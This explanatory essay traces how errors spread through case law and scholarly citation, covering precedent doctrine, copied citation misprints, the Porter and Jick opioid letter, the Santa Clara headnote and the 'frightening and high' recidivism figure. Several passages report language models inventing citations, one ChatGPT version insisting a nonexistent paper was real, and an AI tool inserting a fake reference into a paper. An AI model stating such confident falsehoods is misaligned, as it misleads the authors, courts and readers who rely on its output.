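# How shared AI errors can spread through courts, scholarship and other institutions that build on earlier work

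## How institutions come to rely on earlier documents

Courts, scientific journals, medical guideline panels and government agencies all build new documents on old ones. A judge applies a rule that another judge worked out decades ago. A researcher states a finding in half a sentence and cites the paper that reported it. Few of these writers retest the earlier conclusion, so a mistake in one document can pass into many others, and every repetition makes it look better supported than it is.

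People made and copied such mistakes long before computers. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many writers have drafted with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. These models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and cite works that do not exist. Because many people use the same few models, one mistake can enter many documents at about the same time, through authors who have never read each other. Researchers and courts have documented the nonexistent references well. But the prediction that shared mistakes of fact or law will become accepted authority is so far mostly an inference from how institutions reuse documents and how models err.

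### Why nobody checks everything again

Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, gave the practical reason for following past decisions in his 1921 lectures, *The Nature of the Judicial Process*. If lawyers could reopen every past decision in every case, he said, the labor of judges would increase "almost to the breaking point". Only seven of his court's ten judges sat at a time, and he admitted that a close case might come out one way one week and the other way the next. He thought it would be intolerable for rulings to change with the judges sitting, so they had to "stand by the errors of our brethren of the week before".

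A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must follow or may treat as persuasive, depending on where the decision came from. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) explains that a court in the United States must follow the higher courts that cover its territory. A federal trial court in North Carolina must follow the Fourth Circuit, which is the federal appeals court for its region, and the Supreme Court. A decision from the appeals court that covers Ohio is only persuasive in North Carolina, so its weight depends on how convincing its reasoning is. Appeals courts also follow their own earlier decisions unless they have a good reason, beyond mere disagreement, to depart from them.

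Institutions often treat a past decision as a constraint whether or not they still think it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* contrasts this at length with everyday reasoning, in which someone who doubts an old decision of her own usually just thinks again. English and American law go further than they need to by requiring lower courts to follow even a decision that was wrong under the law of its day. Some courts can remedy this by overruling the earlier decision, which removes its binding force.

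In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court openly acknowledged that following precedent "means sticking to some wrong decisions". The inventor of a Spider-Man toy had sold his patent in exchange for royalties with no end date, but an older Supreme Court decision, *Brulotte*, barred royalties for use of a patent after it expires. The appeals court called that rule "counterintuitive" but applied it, and the Supreme Court declined to overrule it. The majority wrote that following precedent spares everyone "the expense of endless relitigation". To overrule a decision, it required a special justification beyond a good argument that the decision was wrong.

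Fairness is a weaker reason for following wrong decisions than it first appears. If a court wrongly favored one litigant, treating the next one the same way only repeats the mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that equality gives no support to following wrong decisions. Predictability gives some support, because judges are fallible and disagree with each other, and people can plan around a settled rule even when it is a poor one. But that argument has to be weighed against how bad the rule is, and it may not justify a doctrine of precedent as strict as the one many courts apply.

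Scientists rely on earlier papers because they lack the money and years to repeat the work, not because any doctrine obliges them to follow those papers. A scholarly citation names an earlier work as the source of a statement or the support for it, and it stands in for the check that the author did not make. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) write in *Fabricated citations* that each reference "implicitly asserts that a verifiable source exists and supports the claims". Readers generally also assume that the source is right.

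Journals seldom check any of this. The librarian Tay (2025) points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that peer reviewers look at a paper's methods, argument and contribution, while copy editors look at the format of its references. Hardly anyone is responsible for confirming that every cited work exists. Tay attributes this to lack of time, which is also why the paper's author cited the result instead of reproducing it.

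Guideline writers are one step further from the original evidence. They often start from a systematic review, a study that gathers all the evidence meeting criteria fixed in advance to answer one specific question. Cochrane is a nonprofit network that produces such reviews in health care. In *Chapter I*, the introduction to Cochrane's handbook on how to do them, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) note that a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its plan, while decision makers often need an answer much sooner. The World Health Organization has therefore built guidelines on malaria and breastfeeding on dozens of existing Cochrane reviews. A health ministry that adopts such a guideline relies on the organization, which relies on the reviewers, who rely on what the trial investigators reported. Cochrane's founding principles sensibly include avoiding duplicated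 effort, but people also find mistakes by repeating earlier work.

Law and scholarship both have ways to mark documents that are no longer reliable. Lawyers use a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated a decision, including whether any of them reversed or overruled it. The University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard's Symbols on Westlaw and Lexis* describes the two main American citators. Journals use retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, reserves retraction for articles so seriously flawed that "their findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon", as quoted in the publisher MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record*. Citators and retraction notices pass on judgments that someone else has already made and don't test documents for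 errors.

### Three kinds of error

In a hypothetical case, a tenant sues her landlord for the return of a deposit, and her lawyer writes in a brief, "A tenant has three years to sue for a deposit. *Harlow v. Brent*." This passage could contain any of three different kinds of mistake and look the same on the page.

Suppose that three years is correct but no court ever decided a case called *Harlow v. Brent*. A citation to that case is a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a work or court case that does not exist, whoever or whatever produced it. People produce them by misremembering a title, combining the details of two papers, or copying someone else's garbled reference.

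A language model can produce a legal reference from scratch. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text, given everything before it. Legal references have a rigid form (two surnames around a "v.", a volume number, an abbreviation, a page and a year), and the model was trained on a great many of them. When a lawyer asks for a case about deposits, the model can fill every slot with something likely without checking a list of real cases. The result will often be correct for a famous decision, but for an obscure point it may combine real names with plausible numbers.

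Tay compares early ChatGPT, which did not search before answering, to a person citing papers from memory. Many newer systems use retrieval, meaning they first search a database or the web for documents to base the answer on. This has reduced the problem but not ended it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, think it plausible that models give users a mixture of real and invented references and that authors adopt some of them without fully checking. The real references make the invented ones seem more credible.

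Looking up a fabricated citation exposes it, as when the opposing lawyer searches a case-law database for *Harlow v. Brent* and finds nothing. Topaz and his co-authors audited medical papers similarly, counting a reference as fabricated when none of the databases they searched contained it, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The search has to find the work itself, not just a mention of it. When Tay asked a free version of ChatGPT to locate a nonexistent paper, it replied confidently that the paper was real and pointed to a web page that only cited it. A failed search can also mislead, because databases miss some genuine works.

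Now suppose that *Harlow v. Brent* is real and three years is still correct, but the case was about who pays for a broken boiler. The brief contains a misrepresented source, which is a real work or case cited or quoted for something it does not say. Looking up the case only confirms that it exists, so someone has to read the decision to find the error.

Only part of a decision binds later courts, so lawyers need some skill to separate the ruling that resolved the dispute from remarks the judge made along the way. If the *Harlow* judge mentioned in passing that tenants have three years, a brief that presents the remark as the court's ruling misrepresents the case, even if it quotes every word accurately.

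In the last and most awkward version, *Harlow v. Brent* exists, and the judge did rule that a tenant has three years. But the legislature had recently cut the period to two years, and neither side told the judge. The brief now contains an error of substance, which is a false statement of fact or law, with or without a citation. Someone who finds the case in the database and reads it carefully will see that it supports the brief's claim.

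Only independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not derive from the suspect document, can expose this mistake. Here that evidence is the statute. Ten later decisions that repeat the three-year rule relying on *Harlow* add no support for it, although a lawyer who counts them will feel reassured. The citator may reassure her too. The University of Cincinnati College of Law gives the rule of thumb that a case without a warning flag is still good law, but *Harlow* will carry no flag as long as every later court has made the same mistake. In science, the independent evidence might be a repeated experiment or new data, which is usually the most expensive check and the one the researcher hoped to avoid by citing earlier work.

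In law, the effect of an error of substance also depends on the rank of the court that made it. A later judge who notices the statute can disregard *Harlow* if a trial court decided it, but if the state's highest court did, lower courts generally have to keep applying the three-year figure, even after someone points out the mistake, until that court overrules itself or the legislature steps in. Philosophers of law say that a precedent has practical authority, meaning that it helps to make the law, whereas a scientific paper can only give reasons for believing something. A binding decision can therefore be wrong under the law that existed when the court made it and still be an accurate guide to what a trial judge must do later.

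The three defects can also occur together, as when a nonexistent case is cited to support a false rule. The statement before a fabricated citation may be true or false, and deleting the citation does not settle which. Maxim Topaz, the lead author of the medical audit, told CBS News that fake references arise when an author writes a statement of fact and then asks an AI system for a citation to go with it.

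### From entry to correction

An error that spreads goes through four stages. It enters a document, it survives checking, later authors reuse it, and it is then either corrected or left in place.

Topaz saw the beginning of that path in his own work. An AI application he was using to polish a paper inserted a fake citation, which passed several layers of peer review. One editor then noticed it and stopped it before any reader could copy it.

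If the paper had been published with the reference in it, another researcher might have copied the reference into a new bibliography. That would have been an inherited error, one that a document contains because its author relied on an earlier document without checking it. Reuse can also give an error more authority. When a judge copies the three-year rule from the tenant's brief into an opinion, the next lawyer can cite a court instead of an advocate's assertion.

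Which stage matters most depends on the kind of error. A fabricated citation is easy to produce and easy to catch by looking it up, so whether it spreads depends largely on whether the people at the checking stage do so. An error of substance can pass an honest and competent check. Stopping it then depends on correcting both the original document and everything that builds on it.

Cardozo was confident about this final stage. He told his audience that what is erroneous in the work of judges "is pretty sure to perish", because the flaws are visible. His reasoning applies to a rule that keeps producing results people recognize as unjust, but much less to a wrong number of years that everybody copies and nobody compares with the statute.

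He also took comfort in variety: "The eccentricities of judges balance one another." This works when people make mistakes independently. If the tenant's lawyer misreads the deposit statute as giving three years and the landlord's lawyer misreads it as giving one, the briefs conflict, so the judge checks the statute. But if both lawyers ask language models that make the same mistake, the briefs agree, and the judge may reasonably treat agreement between opponents as confirmation, even though there was effectively only one source. Two lawyers who each err independently in one case in ten will both err in one case in a hundred, often in different ways. If they instead rely on the same answers, and those are wrong one time in ten, both will err in one case in ten, always in the same way. Errors are correlated when they occur together, or take the same form, more often than they would if each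 system erred independently. How strongly the errors of different AI models are correlated has to be measured. Correlated errors are also harder to remove, because they enter through many documents at once. None of these documents inherited the mistake from another, so a correction that follows the citations back from one won't reach the others.

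## How false claims spread through scholarly citation

A scholar who copies a reference from another paper's bibliography usually leaves no trace, because a correct copy looks the same as a reference taken from the original. But when dozens of authors repeat an earlier author's wrong page number, most of them probably copied it from each other. Researchers have used such misprints to estimate how often scientists copy references. Others have followed a single claim from paper to paper to see what happens to its meaning.

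### Copied misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* (2003) examined citations to a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. A commercial citation database listed about 4,300 of them, and 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were different from one another, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

Of the 196 authors whose citations contained a misprint, 151 had repeated someone else's error, so Simkin and Roychowdhury counted them as copiers. They assumed that the other 45 had consulted the original, which puts the share of citers who did so at 23% (45 of 196). That is an upper limit, since some of the 45 probably made a new typing error while copying.

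To allow for this, they built a simple model. Each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original. With probability *q* the author then consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference along with any misprint in it. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. If *q* is high, most misprints appear once and go no further. If *q* is low, an early misprint can have many descendants, so the total number of misprints (*T*) becomes large compared with the number of distinct ones (*D*). With *N* citations in all, the model gives

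*q* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*)

which comes to 0.22 for this paper. The formula assumes that the proportion of misprinted citations has settled at a steady level. Without that assumption, and starting from a correct first citation, the answer is 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury rounded these results to "about 20%" and concluded that only a fifth of citers had read the original.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how often authors copy references. They used "reader" to mean anyone who had at least consulted a trusted source, such as the original or a well-kept database, when writing the reference. Such a person may not have read any of the paper. Someone else might study a paper closely and still copy the reference from a colleague's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury thought this was rare, because copying from the original takes no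 more effort, but they later conceded that they could not rigorously prove that copiers hadn't read the paper.

Even that depends heavily on the model. Only 151 of the 4,300 citations, less than 4%, visibly show copying. The rest is inferred from the model, which assumes that authors copy from a random earlier paper. If the misprint that appeared 78 times was in a popular review, a modest number of copiers could account for all 78 appearances, and the model would overestimate how common copying is.

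In a follow-up paper, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tested some other objections. Some authors had repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raised the upper limit from 23% to 29%. The database had also introduced some errors. Of 88 misprints they checked against the citing articles, 16 were correct in print, which they treated as tolerable noise.

Critics also pointed out that two people can make the same typing error by chance. The first paper put the odds of this at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. That is much too low, because at most 36 four-digit numbers differ from a given one in a single digit. The follow-up used odds of one in fifty for a likely misprint. At those odds, about four of the 196 misprints would match by chance, far fewer than 78.

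In the follow-up, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied twelve physics papers and concluded that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other reference lists. The estimated share of citers who consulted the original ranged from 10% to 49% across the papers. All twelve papers were famous, because only famous papers collect enough misprints to count. People more often come across less-cited papers directly, and when Simkin and Roychowdhury adjusted for this using the citation counts of a physics journal, the average share of citers who had read the original rose to about a third.

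A wrong page number does little harm, but they also described a small study by Hoerman and Nowicke in which the copied mistakes affected the meaning. Two sociologists had introduced three distortions when quoting a passage by the philosopher Ortega. Seven later papers both cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Seven papers are too few for a reliable rate, but those six evidently reproduced the sociologists' version while appearing to quote Ortega directly.

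### A claim about muscle disease

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced the citations of one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibers. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every English-language article addressing this belief in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. He found 242 papers with 675 citations among them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

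He called the first distortion citation bias, the systematic ignoring of papers that conflict with a claim. Four experimental papers supporting the belief had become authorities in the field. All came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other experimental papers weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 of them. The other seven had five affected fibers at most, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence. Nobody had rebutted the six critical papers. Other researchers mostly ignored them, as did the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers, even though it had also written two of the six.

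Amplification, the second distortion, occurs when authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, typically reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another through their references. If a review cites four experiments and fifty later papers cite the review, 200 paths lead from those papers to the same four experiments. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. One review lay on 63% of all the paths, and four reviews from one research group lay on 95%. Authors who relied on reviews were unlikely to find the contrary evidence, because none of the reviews mentioned it.

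The third distortion, invention, covers several ways of making a claim look like fact through citation alone. One experimental paper had suggested that the amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as stating outright that the deposits come before other damage to the muscle. Greenberg found versions of this claim about timing in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that did not discuss timing. Some authors also cited brief conference abstracts as if they were full papers, so readers would assume that reviewers had examined methods and data that were never published.

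He also counted citation diversion, his term for misrepresenting what a cited source found, as a form of invention. For example, one laboratory found neither beta amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the belief.

The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and received nine, apparently the most relevant. Eight of them contained citation bias or invention, and some justified the proposed work with a hypothesis that had come to be treated as fact.

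Greenberg suggested that the belief might be a cascade, a series of documents that each follow earlier ones instead of adding independent evidence. To test how much citation bias mattered, he simulated a version of the citation network in which every paper making the claim also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities alongside the supportive ones.

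He did no experiments on whether beta amyloid damages muscle, so his study shows only that researchers stated the claim much more confidently than the published data justified. He also chose which claim to study, and a single case cannot show how common the pattern is. Sorting citations requires judgment, though a second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data.

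### Five sentences about addiction

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic (an opioid painkiller). Among patients with no history of addiction, they found only four reasonably well documented cases of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients given the drugs. They concluded that addiction is rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

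The letter covered hospital patients. A patient could be counted after a single dose, and Porter and Jick didn't say how long treatment lasted or whether anyone checked on the patients after they went home. The letter therefore couldn't show what happens when people with chronic pain take opioids at home for months or years.

Many articles nevertheless cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, and two reviewers independently judged how each article had presented it. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in the hospital. Some went further, including one that CBS News quoted as claiming that pain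 patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

An author could report the letter's numbers correctly but leave out the hospital setting, and that omission turned a narrow observation into general reassurance. The letter was a real source and may have been accurate about its own patients. The articles that cited it introduced the false claim that long-term treatment carries little risk of addiction.

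Some of this spread came from deliberate promotion. Citations of the Porter and Jick letter rose noticeably after 1995, when the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched documents made public through lawsuits and found 3,666 that mentioned the letter or one of 14 other articles. In 1998 OxyContin's manufacturer, Purdue, gave its sales force a template for answering doctors who worried about addiction. The template cited the letter and misstated how long the patients had taken the drugs. An application to the US Food and Drug Administration for Roxicodone, which contains the same opioid as OxyContin, listed the letter among its references without discussing it. Professional societies and nonprofit groups later repeated the industry's claims and cited the same articles,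 probably inadvertently, according to Gupta's team.

Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears. That is plausible, but they measured only citations, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot link the use of these articles to what doctors prescribed. Doctors were also hearing the same message from salespeople and in industry-funded courses, so the letter's effect would be hard to isolate.

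### How often papers misstate their sources

Greenberg and Leung's team both picked claims that had gone badly wrong. To learn how common misrepresented sources are in general, researchers sample references, look up each source and judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies from medicine and estimated that 25.4% of references had some problem. Major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all, affected 11.9% of references, and minor errors affected 11.5%. Error rates in the individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%, so the averages are rough.

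One of the earliest studies, from 1985, gives examples of major and minor errors. One major error was the claim that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span. The sources cited for it never mentioned the disorder. A minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The overall rate also includes many secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that first appeared elsewhere. These may be accurate, but readers who follow the reference won't find the original evidence there.

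Ten years later, Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, updated the analysis to 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. The overall error rate was 16.9%, with 8.0% major and 7.8% minor errors. The apparent improvement comes from a change in how they counted.

Papers often cite a reference more than once, on average 1.56 times in the studies that reported this figure. Many studies counted errors in quotations but divided by the number of references, which makes the rate too high. For 25 errors among 100 references, this old method gives 25%. The new method divides by the estimated number of quotations, about 156, and gives 16%. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to their original 28 studies, they got 17.0%, almost the same as for the full set. Either version of the analysis implies about six major errors in a paper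 with 50 references.

They found no trend in the error rate over roughly forty years. Articles in more prestigious journals had slightly fewer errors, but the relationship was too weak to help a reader much. The adjustment may also make the new figure too low. The error rate averaged 21.5% in the 24 studies that didn't need the adjustment and 12.7% in the 22 that did.

The figures for major errors are probably more dependable. Reviewers generally agreed well on whether a quotation was wrong, but the one study in the 2015 analysis that measured agreement separately for minor errors found it was poor. Other fields have similar problems. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) cites a check of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals that found about 19% left out crucial nuances or entirely misrepresented the earlier research.

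The latest quotations in the medical analysis date from 2022, so people made nearly all these errors without help from chatbots. Baethge and Jergas suggest that theirs may be among the last estimates that AI has hardly affected, which makes it a useful baseline for later audits. The baseline covers only misrepresented sources, because these studies didn't test whether the sources themselves were right.

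### What makes a claim spread

False claims spread partly because copying a reference or citing a review takes minutes, while finding and reading the original can take hours. Chen's team saw signs of this when they used a computer model to compare 13 million citing sentences with the closest matching sentence in the cited paper. The model scored each pair from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones. Scores were higher when the cited paper was free to read, recent, or in the citing author's own field. Authors seem to describe a paper more faithfully when they can easily get and understand it.

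Chen and colleagues also used these data to test the effect of secondary citation. They matched about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same year and field that cited the same claim. In each pair, one paper cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediate paper that had described the original. Papers that also cited an intermediate paper scored 0.06 lower on average, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediate paper's description was less faithful. The researchers call this the "telephone effect", after the game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along.

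The effect is very small on a five-point scale. Citing an intermediate paper doesn't prove that the author relied on it, and a harmless generalization can lower the score as much as a serious mistake. So one extra step seems to do little damage to an average claim. Greenberg's case was worse because almost every path ran through the same few reviews, which all left out the same evidence.

It is harder to tell how much the journal's prestige contributed. A letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* looks authoritative in a reference list, and many readers may not have realized that "Porter and Jick, 1980" was a single paragraph. But Leung's team also checked eleven other letters that the journal printed at about the same time and found a median of eleven citations, so the journal's name alone can't explain why this one had 608. The letter also offered a simple answer to a question that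 worried doctors, and companies had a financial interest in repeating it.

A claim can spread even without data to support it. In 1989 two doctors used a report on a single patient to introduce "pseudoaddiction", the idea that a patient who seems addicted to opioids may really need more of them for untreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found that 224 articles had discussed the concept by 2014. Only 18 added to it or questioned it, and none tested it empirically.

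Jergas and Baethge took seriously the possibility that many citation errors are harmless. A paper doesn't become wrong because one of its references is, and authors sometimes cite earlier work out of courtesy or habit, in sentences the argument doesn't need. Scientific progress may depend much more on ingenuity and persistence than on careful referencing. They also noted that experienced researchers already distrust much of what they read, although busy doctors and the general public are less able to do so.

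There is little direct evidence on how often wrong quotations lead articles to wrong conclusions. In a 2020 study of citations to psychiatric papers, Baethge judged how much each wrong quotation mattered to the message of the article containing it. Baethge and Jergas report that 21% were of high importance, 74% intermediate and only 5% negligible. This is evidence against the idea that most errors occur in passing remarks, but it doesn't show how many of the articles reached a wrong conclusion as a result.

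An error that doesn't affect a paper's own argument can also mislead researchers who later cite that paper. The three papers that misreported the muscle biopsies as confirmation each did so in a single sentence. Ten years later, Greenberg counted 7,848 supportive citation paths from those three citations. That number exaggerates their influence, since paths multiply much faster than papers do, but every path led back to a study that had found no trace of the protein in most of its patients.

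## How flawed authorities spread through case law

A scientist who doubts a much-cited paper can ignore it, but a trial judge generally has to follow the court above hers even when it was wrong. But law also has a safeguard that scholarship lacks, since in most cases each side has a lawyer looking for faults in what the other cites.

### Binding and persuasive spread

Lawyers call the binding part of a decision its holding and the remarks around it dicta. A mistake in a holding spreads quickly and thoroughly through the lower courts that must follow it, but it does not bind courts outside that jurisdiction.

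Judges also borrow statements from courts they don't have to follow, because the reasoning seems good, the author is famous or the judges are busy. This borrowing is less consistent than following binding precedent, but it crosses jurisdictions and spreads dicta as easily as holdings. Higher courts can also borrow from lower ones. Larsen (2026), in *Is History Precedent?*, describes how Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago, wrote without citing evidence that a Chicagoan is much likelier to be attacked on a sidewalk in a rough neighborhood than in an apartment on the 35th floor of the Park Tower. Several trial courts quoted him as authority that people need self-defense more outside the home than inside it, and the Supreme Court quoted him in 2022. He may well have been right, but none of these citations added any evidence.

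Courts also have a reason to keep settled rules that are mistaken, because people plan around them. English lawyers once had a maxim for this, *communis error facit ius*, or "common error makes law". Ernst (2026), in *Burset on the Origins of Statutory Stare Decisis*, presents research by the legal scholar Christian Burset on how they used it. For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the maxim was a reason for judges not to overturn a line of decisions merely because those decisions had misread a statute. By the 1790s some lawyers held instead that precedent could clarify a statute but never change it, and Americans inherited both views. On the older view, enough repetition could turn a legal mistake into law, which it could not do for a false claim about muscle disease.

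### A headnote treated as a holding

A headnote is a summary that an editor prints above a court's opinion. The most famous American example accompanies *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886). California let most landowners, but not railroads, deduct mortgage debt from the taxable value of their property. Southern Pacific argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees "equal protection of the laws" to any person.

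The Supreme Court ruled for the railroad because the state board had included the railroad's fences in its assessment, though county officials should have assessed them, and nobody could separate their value from the total. The Court wrote in its opinion that it therefore did not need to decide the constitutional question.

But the Court's reporter, J.C. Bancroft Davis, who prepared its decisions for publication, added a headnote above the opinion stating flatly that the corporations were persons under the equal protection clause. He also recorded there that Chief Justice Morrison Waite had announced before the argument that the Court did not wish to hear whether the clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does," Waite had said. Davis had checked with Waite, who replied that the note was accurate enough and left it to Davis whether to print it, "inasmuch as we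 avoided meeting the constitutional question". The reply appears in C. Peter Magrath's 1963 biography of Waite.

The remark was genuine, but the Court had not ruled on the point or given any reasons. Three years later, in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith*, the Court agreed that corporations are persons under the amendment and wrote that "it was so held" in *Santa Clara*. The railroad lost anyway. The rule first became part of a holding in 1897, when the Court relied on it to strike down a Texas law that singled out railroads. The Court called corporate personhood well settled, again citing *Santa Clara*.

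The Supreme Court warned against relying on headnotes in 1906, in *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* One side in a dispute over timber land had relied on the headnote to an earlier decision. The Court replied that a headnote "is not the work of the court" and gives only the reporter's understanding of the decision. It added that this headnote misstated the decision. The Court still cites *Detroit Timber* in a notice on the summaries it issues with its opinions. The warning came too late to affect *Santa Clara*, because lawyers could by then cite later opinions for the same rule.

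In the terms used here, *Santa Clara* became a misrepresented source, though whether the rule itself is wrong is a separate dispute. The headnote may not have changed the result, because the justices apparently all agreed, and one of them, Stephen Field, had already ruled the same way in a lower court. But it let the Court treat an important question as closed without ever having explained its answer. Justice William Douglas made that complaint in a 1949 dissent, and Justice Hugo Black had urged the Court to reverse course in 1938. Neither persuaded a majority, and in 1978 the Court cited *Santa Clara* and described the matter as settled for almost a century.

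### A statistic with no data behind it

In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), a Kansas prisoner objected to a treatment program that required him to list all his past sexual activities, including any uncharged crimes. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in an opinion for four of the nine justices, wrote that the rate at which untreated sex offenders commit new crimes "has been estimated to be as high as 80%". He called this a "frightening and high risk of recidivism".

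In *Frightening and High*, Ellman and Ellman (2015) traced the number to its source. Kennedy cited only a 1988 manual for therapists treating imprisoned sex offenders. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, had cited the manual for the same claim in a brief, and Kennedy probably found it there. The Justice Department had published the manual, but its preface explained that the views were the authors' own.

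The manual's only source for the figure was a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a popular magazine. The article stated that most untreated sex offenders released from prison commit more offenses and that "as many as 80% do". It offered no data or reference. Its lead author was a counselor describing the treatment program he ran in an Oregon prison, and he contrasted the number with the lower rate he claimed, also without support, for men who completed the program.

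The claim gained authority at each step, from a magazine to a government manual, a government brief and then four justices. It reached a majority opinion in *Smith v. Doe* (2003), where the Court allowed Alaska to put people on a public registry for sex crimes committed before the registry law existed, because it considered registration a safety measure and not a punishment. Kennedy wrote that "the risk of recidivism posed by sex offenders is 'frightening and high'", citing *McKune*. He left out two qualifications in the original sentence, which had covered only untreated offenders leaving prison and had used "as many as" to make 80% an upper limit.

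A lawyer who checked any one of these citations would have found a real document that contained the claim. To discover the problem, she would have had to follow the chain to the magazine and notice that it ended there.

Ellman and Ellman searched a legal database and found the phrase "frightening and high" in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs from 101 cases. The New York Times column *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court's Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders* reports that by 2017 the phrase had appeared in more than 100 lower-court opinions. The column also reports that a lawyer defending a North Carolina law told the Supreme Court that "this court has recognized" the high rate, citing the Court's own unsupported claim as authority.

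These counts include every opinion that quoted the phrase, whether or not the phrase affected the result. In some cases it was clearly part of the reasoning. Iowa's highest court upheld limits on where sex offenders could live, saying that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the risk, but it cited only *Smith*. In Kansas, a 25-year-old man convicted of having sex with a 15-year-old girl challenged a law that put him under supervision for life. A state psychologist had judged him unlikely to reoffend. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld the law, quoting *Smith* on the dangers posed by sex offenders as a group.

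The best data that Ellman and Ellman cite come from a combined analysis of 21 studies covering nearly 8,000 offenders. In the high-risk group, almost 20% committed a new sex offense within five years of release and 32% within fifteen. For the low-risk group the figures were about 2.5% and 5%. The studies counted only offenses that led to a charge or conviction, so the true rates must be higher. But even the high-risk group's rate would reach 80% only if more reoffenders escaped detection than were caught.

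The Solicitor General's brief in *Smith* started a similar chain by quoting a Justice Department publication as stating that sex offenders are "the least likely to be cured" and "the most likely to reoffend". The publication was a collection of conference speeches, and the words came from a Texas politician who had introduced them with "I like to say". The text of a ballot measure put to California voters later attributed the words to a Justice Department report, and the state's supreme court repeated that attribution.

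### Factual precedents

A court that cites *Smith* for the rule that Alaska's registry is not punishment is using precedent in the ordinary way, but a court that cites it for how often sex offenders commit new crimes is relying on judges for criminology. The legal scholar Allison Orr Larsen named this second practice in *Factual Precedents* (2013). She defines a factual precedent as a lower court's reliance on the Supreme Court's general claim about the world as proof that the claim is true. For example, one federal trial court cited a Supreme Court opinion, instead of medical evidence from the case, for how often carpal tunnel syndrome goes away without surgery.

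Lawyers call such claims legislative facts. They are not specific to the parties, unlike the question of who ran a red light, and Proctor (2024) notes that they may shape rules that bind everyone, which makes them resemble law as well as fact. The federal rules of evidence restrict when judges may accept facts about the parties without proof, but Larsen points out that those restrictions do not cover legislative facts. Judges can take legislative facts from their own research or from briefs that outside groups file late in a case. As a result, opposing lawyers can end up giving the least scrutiny to the claims that affect the most people.

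A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, lists the categories of facts in Larsen's 2013 article. "Imported" facts are taken from one context and used in another, and "strategic" facts are added to a thin record. "Aftermath" facts come from a landmark opinion and help answer the questions it left open. "Historical" facts describe an earlier time, and "premise" facts support a legal rule.

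Larsen argues that none of these factual claims should carry weight merely because the Supreme Court stated them. Justices choose facts partly to tell a persuasive story. Those who join an opinion have debated its rule but may never have discussed the claims in its footnotes. If a lower court finds a study convincing, it can cite the study directly.

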